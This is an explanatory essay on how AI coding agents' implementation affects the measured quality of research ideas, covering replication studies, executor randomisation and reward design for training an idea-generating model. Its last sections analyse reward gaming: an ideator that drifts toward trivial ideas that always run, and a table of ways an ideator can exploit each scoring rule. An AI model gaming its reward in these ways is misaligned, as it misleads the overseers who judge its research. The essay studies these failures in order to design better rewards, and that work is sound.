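Someone who only wants to find the best idea can write fewer programs by repeating only the close competitors. Ning and colleagues started with one program per idea and then expanded only the top two ideas to five programs each, which took 12 programs instead of 20. The agent's loss was 0.32 points, compared with 0.41 with one program per idea and 0.27 with five. This shortcut needs care when used in a reward, because a good idea whose first program happens to fail is not implemented again.

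The study covers one family of models, four types of ideas, small tables and runs that take seconds on an ordinary processor. The fidelity labels come from the same model that wrote the code. Ning and colleagues designed the last round after seeing earlier results, including earlier programs' scores on the final test data for 12 of the 18 tasks. They settled on the main comparisons before opening the new results, but afterwards added the analyses of cost and of repeating only the leading ideas.

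### Giving the same ideas to two models

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about prediction, but its conclusion about implementation is more reassuring. The researchers collected 288 ideas on eight past data-science competitions. For each competition, three language models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, each proposed four changes to a working solution and then two further changes to each result. Each model implemented its own proposals. To get a range of outcomes, the researchers asked for improvements in half the cases and for plausible ideas that would worsen the score in the other half.

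Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the existing code, the text of the idea and the changes to the code. Because the competitions use different metrics, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the score changes on that task. They could use 269 of the 288 ideas.

| Predicting model | Variance explained (*R*²) | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
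| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

All five models underestimated large changes. When the true change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Even so, under a simple normal model, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average achieve about 70% of the best available idea's gain.

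Nobody knows how close 0.49 is to the best possible result. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so chance accounts for part of every outcome and no predictor could reach 1. The figure suggests that the idea and its code together determine at least about half of the variance in outcomes, since no predictor can systematically explain variation due to chance.

In a further test, Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 proposed a separate set of ideas for three tasks, and each implemented both its own ideas and the other's. For 58 of the 66 ideas, the two implementations scored within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, including 25 with identical scores. Among the other eight, some differences arose because the implementer had to make a major choice, such as which additional data to use. Others came from failures, such as a program that set its own time limit, stopped before training finished and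 submitted a trivial prediction.

In the other test, the predicting models saw the idea without the code. *R*² fell for the three strongest models and barely changed for the other two. If the text of the idea determined everything that matters, the code should add nothing, so the fall is weak evidence that implementation has some effect. Most of the changes were within the margin of error, and the code may simply have helped the models understand the idea.

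### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies used very different specifications. Bansal and colleagues asked for one change at a time, with models, features and settings named and enough detail for another engineer to implement it from the text alone. One of their ideas changes a classifier's regularization setting from 0.3 to 0.03, and there is hardly more than one way to program that. Ning and colleagues required every specification to leave meaningful choices open. Implementation noise will therefore be small when an ideator proposes exact settings and larger when it proposes new mechanisms.

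A quarter of a standard deviation is a larger difference than it sounds, because the spread includes ideas that the models had designed to do harm. Many of the ideas changed the score by less than 0.25 standard deviations, so two implementations of the same idea can score that close together even if one improves the score and the other lowers it.

Both studies also found many near-identical scores and a few very different ones. In a typical case from Ning and colleagues, ten of the twelve programs for one idea classified 140 of the same 160 test examples correctly, and the other two classified 138 correctly. At the other extreme, the accuracies of eight programs for a support vector machine had a standard deviation of almost 14 points. Two programs reached 55.87% accuracy, while a third reached 17.11%. The third stopped its solver after 300 steps, before it had found a solution, and also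 used different settings. The specification allowed such a limit, and the judge had labelled all eight programs faithful.

Counting the pairs that agree can hide the effect of such failures. Suppose 58 of 66 pairs differ by 0.05 standard deviations and the other eight by 1.5. Differences between implementations would account for about 14% of the variance in outcomes, and almost all of that would come from the eight pairs. Most readers would still conclude from the count that the implementer hardly matters.

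Rare failures need a different remedy from steady noise. A designer can have two programs written for each idea, and a third if their scores differ by more than a set amount. Comparing the scores catches programs that score too high as well as those that score too low. If 6% of programs go badly wrong, independently of each other, about 11% of pairs will disagree, and both programs will be wrong in only 0.4% of pairs.

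Neither study tested large training runs. Ning and colleagues allowed five minutes for each fit, and Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. Training a large language model involves many processors, low-precision arithmetic and schedules that last for days. These create more opportunities for subtle errors, such as the incomplete shuffling behind the Sophia optimizer's early lead.

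The studies also provide little evidence about difficult ideas or coders of very different ability. Nearly all the programs in both studies ran, but changing the executor can sharply reduce the share of harder ideas that run at all. Neither study tuned each implementation separately, which may have worsened the results for some ideas.

### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Averaging works best when programs go wrong in different ways. Engineers have relied on programs failing differently in safety-critical software, where several teams write the same program and the system acts on the majority's answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 by having 27 programmers independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

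In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Each combination produced one program from the original specification, and 48 programs passed an initial set of 200 tests. The researchers then ran these 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

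Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 covers all three. The mistake appeared in programs from different models and in all three programming languages. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

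Still, when Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed more than 10,000 times. But if two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, the group failed as well. Likewise, averaging over several implementations of an idea reduces the effect of an unusual bug, but not of a common misunderstanding of the idea.

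The experiment had one program per combination, so it doesn't show how often repeated copies of one model fail together. Copies probably do so at least as often as different models, since they share the same training data, habits and gaps in knowledge. Twelve fresh programs from one model all reflect that model's way of coding, so they aren't twelve independent attempts to implement the idea.

A correlation makes the consequence visible. Let ρ be the correlation between the implementation effects of two programs for the same idea. The variance of the mean becomes

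*v* = *s*_M²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*] + *s*_R²/(*JK*)

and extra programs cannot reduce it below ρ*s*_M². With ρ at 0.3 and the other values as before, four programs bring the idea's share to 0.65 instead of 0.76. Even an unlimited number of programs brings it to only 0.77.

The designer cannot see this problem in one executor's results, because an error that affects all programs for an idea shifts their scores together and so looks like a property of the idea. In this example, an analysis of four programs per idea would give a share of 0.85, when the true figure is 0.65. The higher figure is correct for measuring quality with this executor alone, since *Q*ₑ by definition includes the executor's consistent mistakes, but it is too high as a guide to how well the ideator's judgment will carry over to other executors. The shares of about 0.9 that Ning and colleagues measured have the same limitation.

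Using different models as executors reduces shared failures, but the repeated experiment shows that it doesn't eliminate them. These failures can show which parts of a specification need more detail. Ron and colleagues traced some of theirs to an ambiguous definition of an angle. If several models misread the same requirement, the designer should rewrite it, add a test for it and discard the old scores, because more programs written from the old text would repeat the error.

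### Many analysts, one data set

Research on data analysis suggests what happens when a specification leaves nearly everything open. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a data set, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left all other decisions to them. The study used three data sets, including a well-known one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Four language models worked under five sets of instructions, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. Another model checked all 4,946 runs for invalid methods and accepted 3,303.

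Even the accepted runs disagreed, with estimates on a question about television news and political views ranging from negative to positive. Agents encouraged to search for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data set, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

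Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found more agreement. They had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each test 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. The agents used many different methods, but most of their estimates were close to those of the human teams. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for support for the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%.

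They also had the agents reproduce the results of an earlier paper with different amounts of information. From a description of the methods alone, the agents matched the sign and statistical significance of 69% and 78% of the published results, but almost none of the exact numbers. With the original code, they matched everything except one misprint in the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues traced the differences mainly to four undocumented choices about the data, such as how to treat a value that meant "no answer" to an income question. As with research ideas, a loose description may be enough to reproduce the direction of an effect, but its exact size depends on undocumented details.

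The evidence on how much an agent's assigned beliefs matter is mixed. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given different personas reached different and often opposing conclusions. On immigration data that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of teams with different ideologies. Differences in the wording of the personas or the models used may explain the disagreement. Either way, the executor's instructions need to stay the same for every idea and should not reveal who proposed an idea or what result the designer hopes for.

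These studies probably overstate the problem for machine-learning experiments. A data analyst chooses how to measure the outcome and what to conclude from it, but in a well-designed research loop, a separate program computes the score on data the executor cannot change. The many choices the executor makes within its own program can still affect the result.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* also proposes measuring the probability that another plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. The equivalent for a research idea is the share of fresh implementations that score at least as high as the reported program. If eight out of twelve do, the reported gain fairly describes the idea for that executor. If none do, most of the gain probably comes from the code or from luck, and the ideator should not be rewarded for it.

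## Comparing sources of ideas by random assignment

Writing twelve programs for each idea is practical when a coding model needs less than a minute per program, but not when each attempt takes a skilled researcher 100 hours. Often, though, the designer only needs to compare the average quality of ideas from different *sources*, such as an ideator before and after training, a model and human experts, or two rules for picking ideas from a long list. One execution per idea can be enough for this, provided that the designer randomly assigns ideas to the people or models that execute them.

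### Why one execution can be enough

If executors choose their own ideas, the ablest may pick the most promising ones, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the two produced the good results. A random draw gives every source the same chance of getting strong and weak executors. The gap between the average scores of two sources then estimates

*D* = E[*Q*ₑ(*i*) | *i* from source 1] − E[*Q*ₑ(*i*) | *i* from source 2]

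where each average runs over the source's ideas and over the executors in the pool. The executors' general skill, *S*ₑ, has the same expected value in both terms and cancels out. The idea effect and the interaction remain.

Suppose the ideas from each source differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and everything else (executor, program and seed) adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one execution per idea, the standard error of *D* is about 0.7 points for 20 ideas per source and 0.22 for 200. But the score of any single idea is no more reliable in the larger trial, because four-fifths of its variance still comes from the execution. Choosing the idea with the highest score would therefore mostly select for a good executor or a lucky run.

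The answer also holds only for executors like those in the pool. If one source proposed only ideas like A from the earlier example of two coders, and another proposed only ideas like B, the first source would score higher with a pool of weak coders and the second with a pool of strong ones.

Nor does random assignment remove execution bias, such as the penalty on a source whose ideas need more code.

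### The ideation-execution study

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports such a trial, in which people carried out the ideas. The ideas came from the same team's earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), and all concerned new ways of prompting language models. For that study, 49 researchers each wrote one idea. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining ideas, about 200 per topic, in a tournament. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and reviewers scored them without knowing where they came from.

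The execution trial had three stages:

1. Each participant named preferred topics and received an anonymous idea on one of them, drawn at random from the human or the AI ideas.
2. The participant had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. Changes to the experimental details were allowed if the participant logged them, but substantial changes to the proposed method were not.
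3. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know the source of the ideas, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project.

Forty-three participants finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, after an average of 103 hours each. The table gives the mean scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Reviewers could only predict a method's effectiveness before execution, but afterwards they judged its results.

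| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and ended up lower on all four. The final differences are significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but on none if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is right, because the trial randomly assigned ideas to executors, and four reviews of one paper all reflect the same executor and the same results. For effectiveness, the published p-value implies a 95% interval from about 1.7 points in favour of the human ideas to 0.4 points in favour of the AI ideas.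 The trial therefore doesn't settle whether the AI ideas were worse, but it makes a large AI advantage unlikely.

Si and colleagues put more weight on the change in each idea's score, arguing that subtracting the earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. This works only if the earlier and later scores are strongly correlated. If both have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas, so the subtraction probably added noise.

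The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores. Of this, 1.17 points are the AI ideas' lead before execution and 0.66 points are their deficit afterwards. The change is significant mainly because it includes that lead. The larger fall is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals relative to the human ones, but weaker evidence about which ideas were better. A comparison of two sources of ideas should use the scores after execution as its main result.

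Part of the head start was probably luck. Over all 49 ideas from each source, predicted effectiveness had averaged 5.10 for the human ideas and 5.48 for the agent's top-ranked ideas, a much smaller gap than in the subset that participants executed. The reviews were also noisy: when the team split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second review of the same proposals would therefore have narrowed the gap even if nobody had executed them. With the averages over all 49 ideas as the baseline, the AI ideas' scores fall by about 1.0 point more than the human ideas' scores, rather than 1.83 points more.

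The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that people rate product ideas more highly when their descriptions are longer. Length could therefore have raised the scores the AI ideas received before execution.

### How equal the execution was

Random assignment makes the two groups of executors equal in expectation, but with only 43 people, chance could still leave real differences between the groups. The study recorded several measures that help check for such differences.

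| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the proposal (1–10) | 6.48 | 6.42 |
| Quality of the code (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Soundness of the project (1–10) | 5.38 | 4.73 |
| Hours spent | 112.6 | 93.7 |
| Executor's familiarity with the topic (1–5) | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Executor's earlier papers (median) | 5 | 11 |
| Logged changes per idea | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The nearly equal faithfulness scores make it unlikely that executors tested something else when they received an AI idea. The review form showed the original outline only after reviewers had given their other scores, so departures from the plan could not affect those scores. However, reviewers knew the results when they judged faithfulness. A stricter check would have them judge it without seeing the results.

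The equal code scores are weak evidence that the projects were executed equally well. They reflect whether the code was complete, well organised and easy for someone else to run, so a tidy program with shuffled weights would score well. Soundness is the closest item to a measure of execution, as it covers technical correctness, the choice of data and baselines, and whether the project was "well-executed". The AI projects scored 0.65 points lower on soundness. Their executors may have done worse work, but each proposal came with a step-by-step plan of experiments, so a weak plan could also have lowered the score. Reviewers' disappointment with the results could have lowered it too.

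Executors spent 17% less time on the AI ideas. They may have put in less effort, or the ideas themselves may have led to fewer hours, either because they needed less work or because early results gave people little reason to continue. In the second case, correcting the scores for hours would remove part of the effect under study. The people who worked on AI ideas also knew their topics better and had typically published more, which would tend to favor the AI ideas.

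The logged changes allow a more direct test. Six AI ideas and no human ideas called for people to evaluate the outputs, and the executors used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One proposal had impressed reviewers with its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, but after execution a reviewer criticised the project for having no human evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas hardly changed the results, so these substitutions cannot explain the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores. An ideator that proposes studies its executor lacks the time or money to run has also arguably shown poor judgment, because the instructions asked for ideas that fit into three months.

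Executors also had to fill gaps in the ideas. They supplied or changed the wording of prompts 13 times for the 19 human ideas and 7 times for the 24 AI ideas, so the human ideas may have benefited more from the executors' own skill. But executors changed the data more often for AI ideas (18 times, compared with 11 for human ideas), and one AI idea relied on a data set that does not exist.

Missing projects are a bigger problem. Sixty-six people started and 43 finished. One project ended because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method, and the other 22 people left for personal reasons. Random assignment balanced the original 66, but the 43 who finished are still balanced only if leaving had nothing to do with how the project was going. If ten of those who left had been working on human ideas that would have scored 3 for effectiveness, and the remaining dropouts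 would not have changed the AI average, the human average would be 4.17, level with the AI ideas. There is no sign that this happened, but the 43 finished projects cannot rule it out. Removing the vague idea also biases the comparison in favour of its source, since vagueness is a fault in an idea.

Random assignment prevented executors from picking the better ideas, and anonymity prevented reviewers from marking a project down because they knew that a model had proposed it. The faithfulness scores and logged changes make it unlikely that executors rewrote the AI ideas' methods. Differences in care, bugs and the quality of the experiments could still explain the results.

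Reviewers may also have reacted to something other than the method. They scored whole papers, including the writing, the analysis and the choice of baselines, and much of that was the executor's work. The novelty scores suggest how much this can matter. Carrying out an idea does not make it less original, but the AI ideas lost 1.05 points for novelty and the human ideas lost 0.01. The new reviewers may have understood each method better, or poor results may have made it look less original.

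The AI ideas in the trial were about prompting and came from a model released in 2024, so the findings about AI ideas are out of date. The trial's design and the questions it raises about execution are still useful.

### When each source executes its own ideas

Many comparisons let each source carry out its own ideas, or give one source more chances than the other. *The Ideation Bottleneck* compared 912 economics papers written by AI systems with 41 written by humans. The human papers came from leading journals, which had already rejected many weaker ones, while the AI papers had not been through any such selection. Language models scored the ideas from summaries of each finished paper's abstract and introduction. Researchers often reword these sections after seeing their results, so the execution may have affected the idea scores. Separating ideas from execution more cleanly would require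 human economists to carry out some of the AI ideas and AI systems to carry out some of the human ones.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that make a language model less prone to faults such as deceiving or flattering users. The best of their methods did better than the ideas of 28 human researchers. But each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one idea and could not revise it after a test. The agents tested and revised theirs, and needed six hours on average to overtake the best human idea. The comparison is a fair test of two ways to get a working method, but it provides little evidence about whose first ideas were better.

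The same study also included a comparison that was closer to like-for-like. Giving the agents a human-written idea to start from did not improve their final results. The same kind of agent did the work with and without a human idea, so agent skill cannot explain the lack of a difference. Either the human ideas were no better as starting points, or hours of revision erased any advantage they had.

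### One firm develops every idea

A researcher can also hold the executor constant instead of randomising it. Kornish and Ulrich (2014) did this in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, using data from Quirky, a company that developed household products from ideas sent in by the public. Bettencourt (2017) writes in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* that the study covered 160 products in Quirky's online shop. Consumers and experts who did not know the products read the original ideas. The consumers rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and the experts predicted how many units it would sell. Kornish and Ulrich then compared the ratings and predictions with actual sales.

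Ideas that consumers rated one standard deviation higher tended to have sales rates about 50% higher. Experts' ratings were less useful for predicting sales. Kornish told Morwood in an interview that the seven experts disagreed with each other, whereas about 100 consumers had rated each idea. Panel size explains only part of the difference, because samples of 20 consumers gave reliable predictions.

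The study also measured consumers' interest in the finished designs. Ratings of the raw ideas predicted that interest better than the interest predicted sales. Quirky's designers therefore seem to have preserved much of the difference between good and bad ideas, and most of the uncertainty seems to have entered later, perhaps through prices, marketing or luck. The relationship between the idea ratings and interest in the designs may look stronger than it is, since both were measured with survey questions about buying.

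Using one firm removes differences in skill from the comparison, but effort may still differ. A firm that expects a product to sell can give it more design time and a better place in the shop. If consumers like the same ideas as the firm does, the extra effort will make those ideas look more valuable than they are. *Quirky*, a business case study, describes a company struggling to manage a rapidly growing number of products, so products from busy periods may also have received less attention.

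Kornish and Ulrich acknowledge in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* that selection and errors in measuring the ideas' quality are also problems. Quirky developed only ideas it had chosen from more than 100 submissions a week, so an idea that consumers rated poorly must have had some other strength to get through. Selection and measurement error would both usually weaken the link between ratings and sales, so they could make the 50% figure too low, while unequal effort could make it too high. Developing a random sample of submissions, each on a fixed budget, would remove most of this doubt.

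Ratings predicted outcomes at Quirky but hardly at all in the ideation-execution study. This may be partly because each research idea in that study had its own executor, whose skill added noise to the idea's score. If ideas accounted for a fifth of the variance in scores, the correlation between ratings and scores could not exceed √0.2, or about 0.45, even with perfect ratings. Noisy ratings from a few reviewers lower the correlation further, and a weak correlation is hard to detect with about 20 ideas per group.

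### A trial with coding models as executors

Given the scatter in the effectiveness scores, a study would need about 100 ideas per source to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.66 points, the gap between human and AI ideas after execution. If people executed all 200 ideas at 100 hours each, the study would take 20,000 hours of skilled work. With coding models as executors, a study can reach this size and avoid several of the weaknesses above.

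1. **Define the source completely.** The selection rule and the effort are part of it. The 2024 study compared the agent's top-ranked ideas with human ideas that their authors placed, on average, in the top 43% of their own past ideas, and 37 of the 49 authors had thought of theirs on the spot. When one of the researchers reranked the agent's ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 choices matched the agent's, and the average overall score before execution rose from 4.83 to 5.32. The same model with a different selection rule is a different source.
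2. **Draw ideas at random from each source's final output.** Use the same template for all of them and hide their origin.
3. **Give each executor one idea from each source.** Use a new session for each idea and randomise the order. Comparing the two scores within each executor removes its general skill from the error. Suppose ideas have a standard deviation of 1 point, executors 1.5, and program and seed together 1. With 20 ideas per source, the standard error falls from 0.65 points with separate executors to 0.45 with shared ones.
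4. **Count every idea that was assigned.** An idea that is too vague or never runs gets a value fixed in advance. If the computing service fails, run the same idea again.
5. **Analyse by idea.** Average the seeds and reviews for each idea before comparing the sources.

If one coding model executes every idea, random assignment is unnecessary, but the result holds only for that model. A trained ideator may beat its earlier version only because it has learned what that model programs well. To test for this, the designer can add executors that weren't used in training and report the difference between the two ideators separately for each executor. An improvement that appears only with the executor used in training will probably disappear when that executor is replaced.

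## Turning results into a reward for the ideator

Comparing two ideators takes one set of results, but training an ideator takes thousands. The training algorithm requires a numerical reward for each of them, including the runs that crashed. The reward a designer assigns to a crashed run can determine what the ideator learns.

### An experiment with execution rewards

The best evidence comes from a training loop that Si and colleagues built and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. On a mathematics task, their ideator tried to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that brought a small language model to 48.0% accuracy. On a pre-training task, it changed the code that trains another small language model from scratch for 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the model's loss. On both tasks, a run without a valid score earned 0.

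If one of the coding model's ten edits doesn't fit the existing code, the model may revise it twice. The executor then runs the first edit that fits. It doesn't check that the edit does what the idea says, and it doesn't repair programs that crash during training. During development, several programs changed the network in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict. To prevent this, Si and colleagues wrote a scoring routine that reveals one word at a time.

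They also used GRPO to train the ideator, the language model Qwen3-30B. In each round, the ideator proposes a group of ideas. GRPO compares each idea's reward with the group's average, then makes the above-average ideas more likely and the others less likely. A round had 256 ideas on the mathematics task and 128 on the pre-training task, where each idea needed eight processors.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in 40 rounds on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 in 68 rounds on the pre-training task. On both tasks, the highest reward in each round fluctuated but did not improve.

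These averages include the zeros, so they can rise even if the ideas don't improve. On the mathematics task, a program that only matches the baseline earns 0.48. If every working program only matched the baseline, an increase in the execution rate (the share of ideas that run and return a valid score) from 53% to 71% would produce the reported rise. On the pre-training task, where the baseline earns 0.307, the increase would be from 63% to 80%. Even at the end of training, the average proposal earned less than the unchanged baseline would have.

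The change in the ideator's proposals fits this explanation. At the start, 51 of 128 pre-training proposals either replaced one standard method of rescaling the network's internal values with another or averaged the network's weights over recent steps. By the end, 119 of 128 used one of these two simple ideas. In a summary for general readers, Si and colleagues write that the models converged on "safe, simple ideas".

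The ideator's reasoning also became much shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length. Over the first 20 rounds, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning in each round consistently ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. The executor never saw the reasoning, so its length could not have caused the failures directly. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning tends to produce more complex ideas, which are harder to program.

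Most failures in their examples involved software packages that the executor could not install or complicated changes. One idea that ran set a tighter limit on how far training could change the model's early words than its later ones, and reached 59.8% accuracy. A more elaborate version added a second limit for each group of answers, but its code failed, so it would have earned a reward of 0 in training.

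Execution rates also depend heavily on the executor. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's 50 ideas ran when it implemented them itself, but 42% ran when GPT-5 implemented them. On the pre-training task, switching to GPT-5 lowered the rate from 90% to 78%. Si and colleagues describe the executor's limits as a source of noise in the reward, but these limits also produce execution bias if complicated ideas fail more often.

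They used the same kind of executor for evolutionary search, in which a model proposes new ideas based on earlier ones and their scores, without any change to its weights. A language model then sorted the ideas into hyperparameter changes, which only alter existing settings, and algorithmic changes, which need new code. In the table, higher accuracy and lower loss are better.

| Task and model | Share of hyperparameter ideas | Hyperparameter: average | Hyperparameter: best | Algorithmic: average | Algorithmic: best |
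|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy, GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Mathematics accuracy, Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 41.1% | 48.4% | 69.4% | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Mathematics accuracy, Claude-4.5-Opus | 3.7% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| Pre-training loss, GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Pre-training loss, Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
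| Pre-training loss, Claude-4.5-Opus | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Hyperparameter ideas had the better average in five of the six rows, but algorithmic ideas had the best score in four. Maximising average reward would therefore tend to favour hyperparameter ideas, even before failures are counted. The best scores are harder to compare because a larger group has more chances of a high score. For the mathematics task, for example, GPT-5 proposed about 475 algorithmic ideas and 25 hyperparameter ideas.

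The search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, so execution results can lead a model to much better methods. This gain doesn't show that search is better than reinforcement learning, because the search used stronger models than Qwen3-30B.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies for the loss of variety. They showed the ideator earlier ideas and results, rewarded it for longer output, and penalised it for repeating ideas from the previous round. The length reward stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. The penalty kept the ideas varied without clearly improving their scores. They stopped all three trials early, and none of the remedies changed the reward assigned to a failed run.

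### The incentive created by a zero

Suppose idea A is a new training objective. Its program runs 40% of the time and scores 0.60 when it does. Idea B is a minor change whose program runs 90% of the time and scores 0.48, the same as the baseline. The table shows the expected reward for each idea under four rules.

| Rule | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, failure earns 0 | 0.240 | 0.432 |
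| Up to three attempts, then 0 | 0.470 | 0.480 |
| Up to four attempts, then 0 | 0.522 | 0.480 |
| One attempt, failure earns the baseline's score | 0.528 | 0.480 |

If each idea gets one attempt and a failed run scores zero, A's expected reward is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 and B's is 0.90 × 0.48 = 0.432. A would have to run more than 72% of the time to overtake B. An ideator that proposes both equally often gets an average reward of 0.336. If it stops proposing A, its average rises to 0.432, but its best score falls from 0.60 to 0.48. The gain in the average is about as large as the one Si and colleagues saw on the mathematics task.

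With three attempts, the chance that at least one program for A runs is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, which is not quite high enough for A to lead. With four attempts, the chance is 87%, and A leads. If a failure receives the baseline score of 0.48, A leads after one attempt, because its expected reward is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.528.

The penalty from a zero reward depends on the metric's scale. On the pre-training task, the best idea from the searches had a loss of 3.141, which would give a reward of 0.318, compared with 0.307 for the baseline. Relative to the baseline, a failure therefore lowered the reward about 27 times as much as the best idea raised it. That idea would have had to run more than 96% of the time to get a higher average reward than a trivial change that always ran. If the reward had been the gain over the baseline, a failed idea would have received the same reward as the baseline.

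### Why noise slows learning but related failures redirect it

GRPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods. In their simplest form, the average change to the ideator in one round is

Σᵢ π(*i*) *r̄*(*i*) ∇log π(*i*)

Here π(*i*) is the probability that the ideator proposes idea *i*, *r̄*(*i*) is the idea's average reward over many executions, and ∇log π(*i*) is the change to the ideator's weights that makes the idea more likely. Each idea contributes this change in proportion to its average reward.

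Noise that averages zero for every idea doesn't change *r̄*(*i*), so it doesn't change the average direction of learning, but it does make individual rounds less accurate. If the noise has four times the variance of the differences between ideas, the ideator needs roughly five times as many results for an equally reliable update. GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so noise makes the useful part of each update smaller.

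Even crashes can be harmless in this sense. Suppose faulty processors crash 20% of runs, regardless of the idea. If failed runs receive a reward of zero, the expected rewards of A and B fall to 0.192 and 0.346. The gap shrinks by a fifth but the order stays the same, so the ideator learns the same preference more slowly.

Failures related to the idea change *r̄*(*i*). With a single attempt and failures scored as zero, *r̄*(*i*) equals the execution rate multiplied by the average score of working programs. This dependence on the execution rate is execution bias, so more data will not correct it.

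Noise is harmless only while the ideator keeps proposing both kinds of idea. When 119 of 128 proposals use the same two ideas, only nine remain for testing all the others.

### Comparing the possible rules

A designer can change the value of a failure, the number of attempts, or the way the results combine into a reward.

| Rule | What it rewards | How an ideator can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure earns zero | Running reliably, and then scoring well | Propose trivial changes that always run |
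| Failure earns the baseline's score | The expected gain over the baseline | Propose ideas that never run when a working idea might do harm |
| Drop failed runs | The score of the programs that run | Propose unstable methods whose bad runs crash |
| Allow several attempts | Running at least once within the limit | Propose ideas that use up far more compute than others |
| Average several implementations | The same as the rule for a single run, with less noise | The same way as the rule for a single run |
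| Keep the best of several implementations | The best result within a budget | Propose ideas with erratic scores |
| Score feasibility separately | A chosen balance of gain and execution rate | Raise whichever score is easier to raise |
| Subtract the executor's average | Doing better than that executor usually does | Propose whatever suits that executor |
| Shrink scores by their reliability | Gains that repeated tests confirm | Stay close to ideas that already have many tests |

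**Giving a failed run the baseline's score** usually reflects the real loss better than giving it zero, because the team can still use the old method. But an idea that never runs then earns more than one that runs and scores below the baseline. In the searches on the mathematics task, algorithmic ideas averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, below the baseline's 48.0%. Under this rule, an ideator could have beaten that average by proposing ideas that no executor could run.

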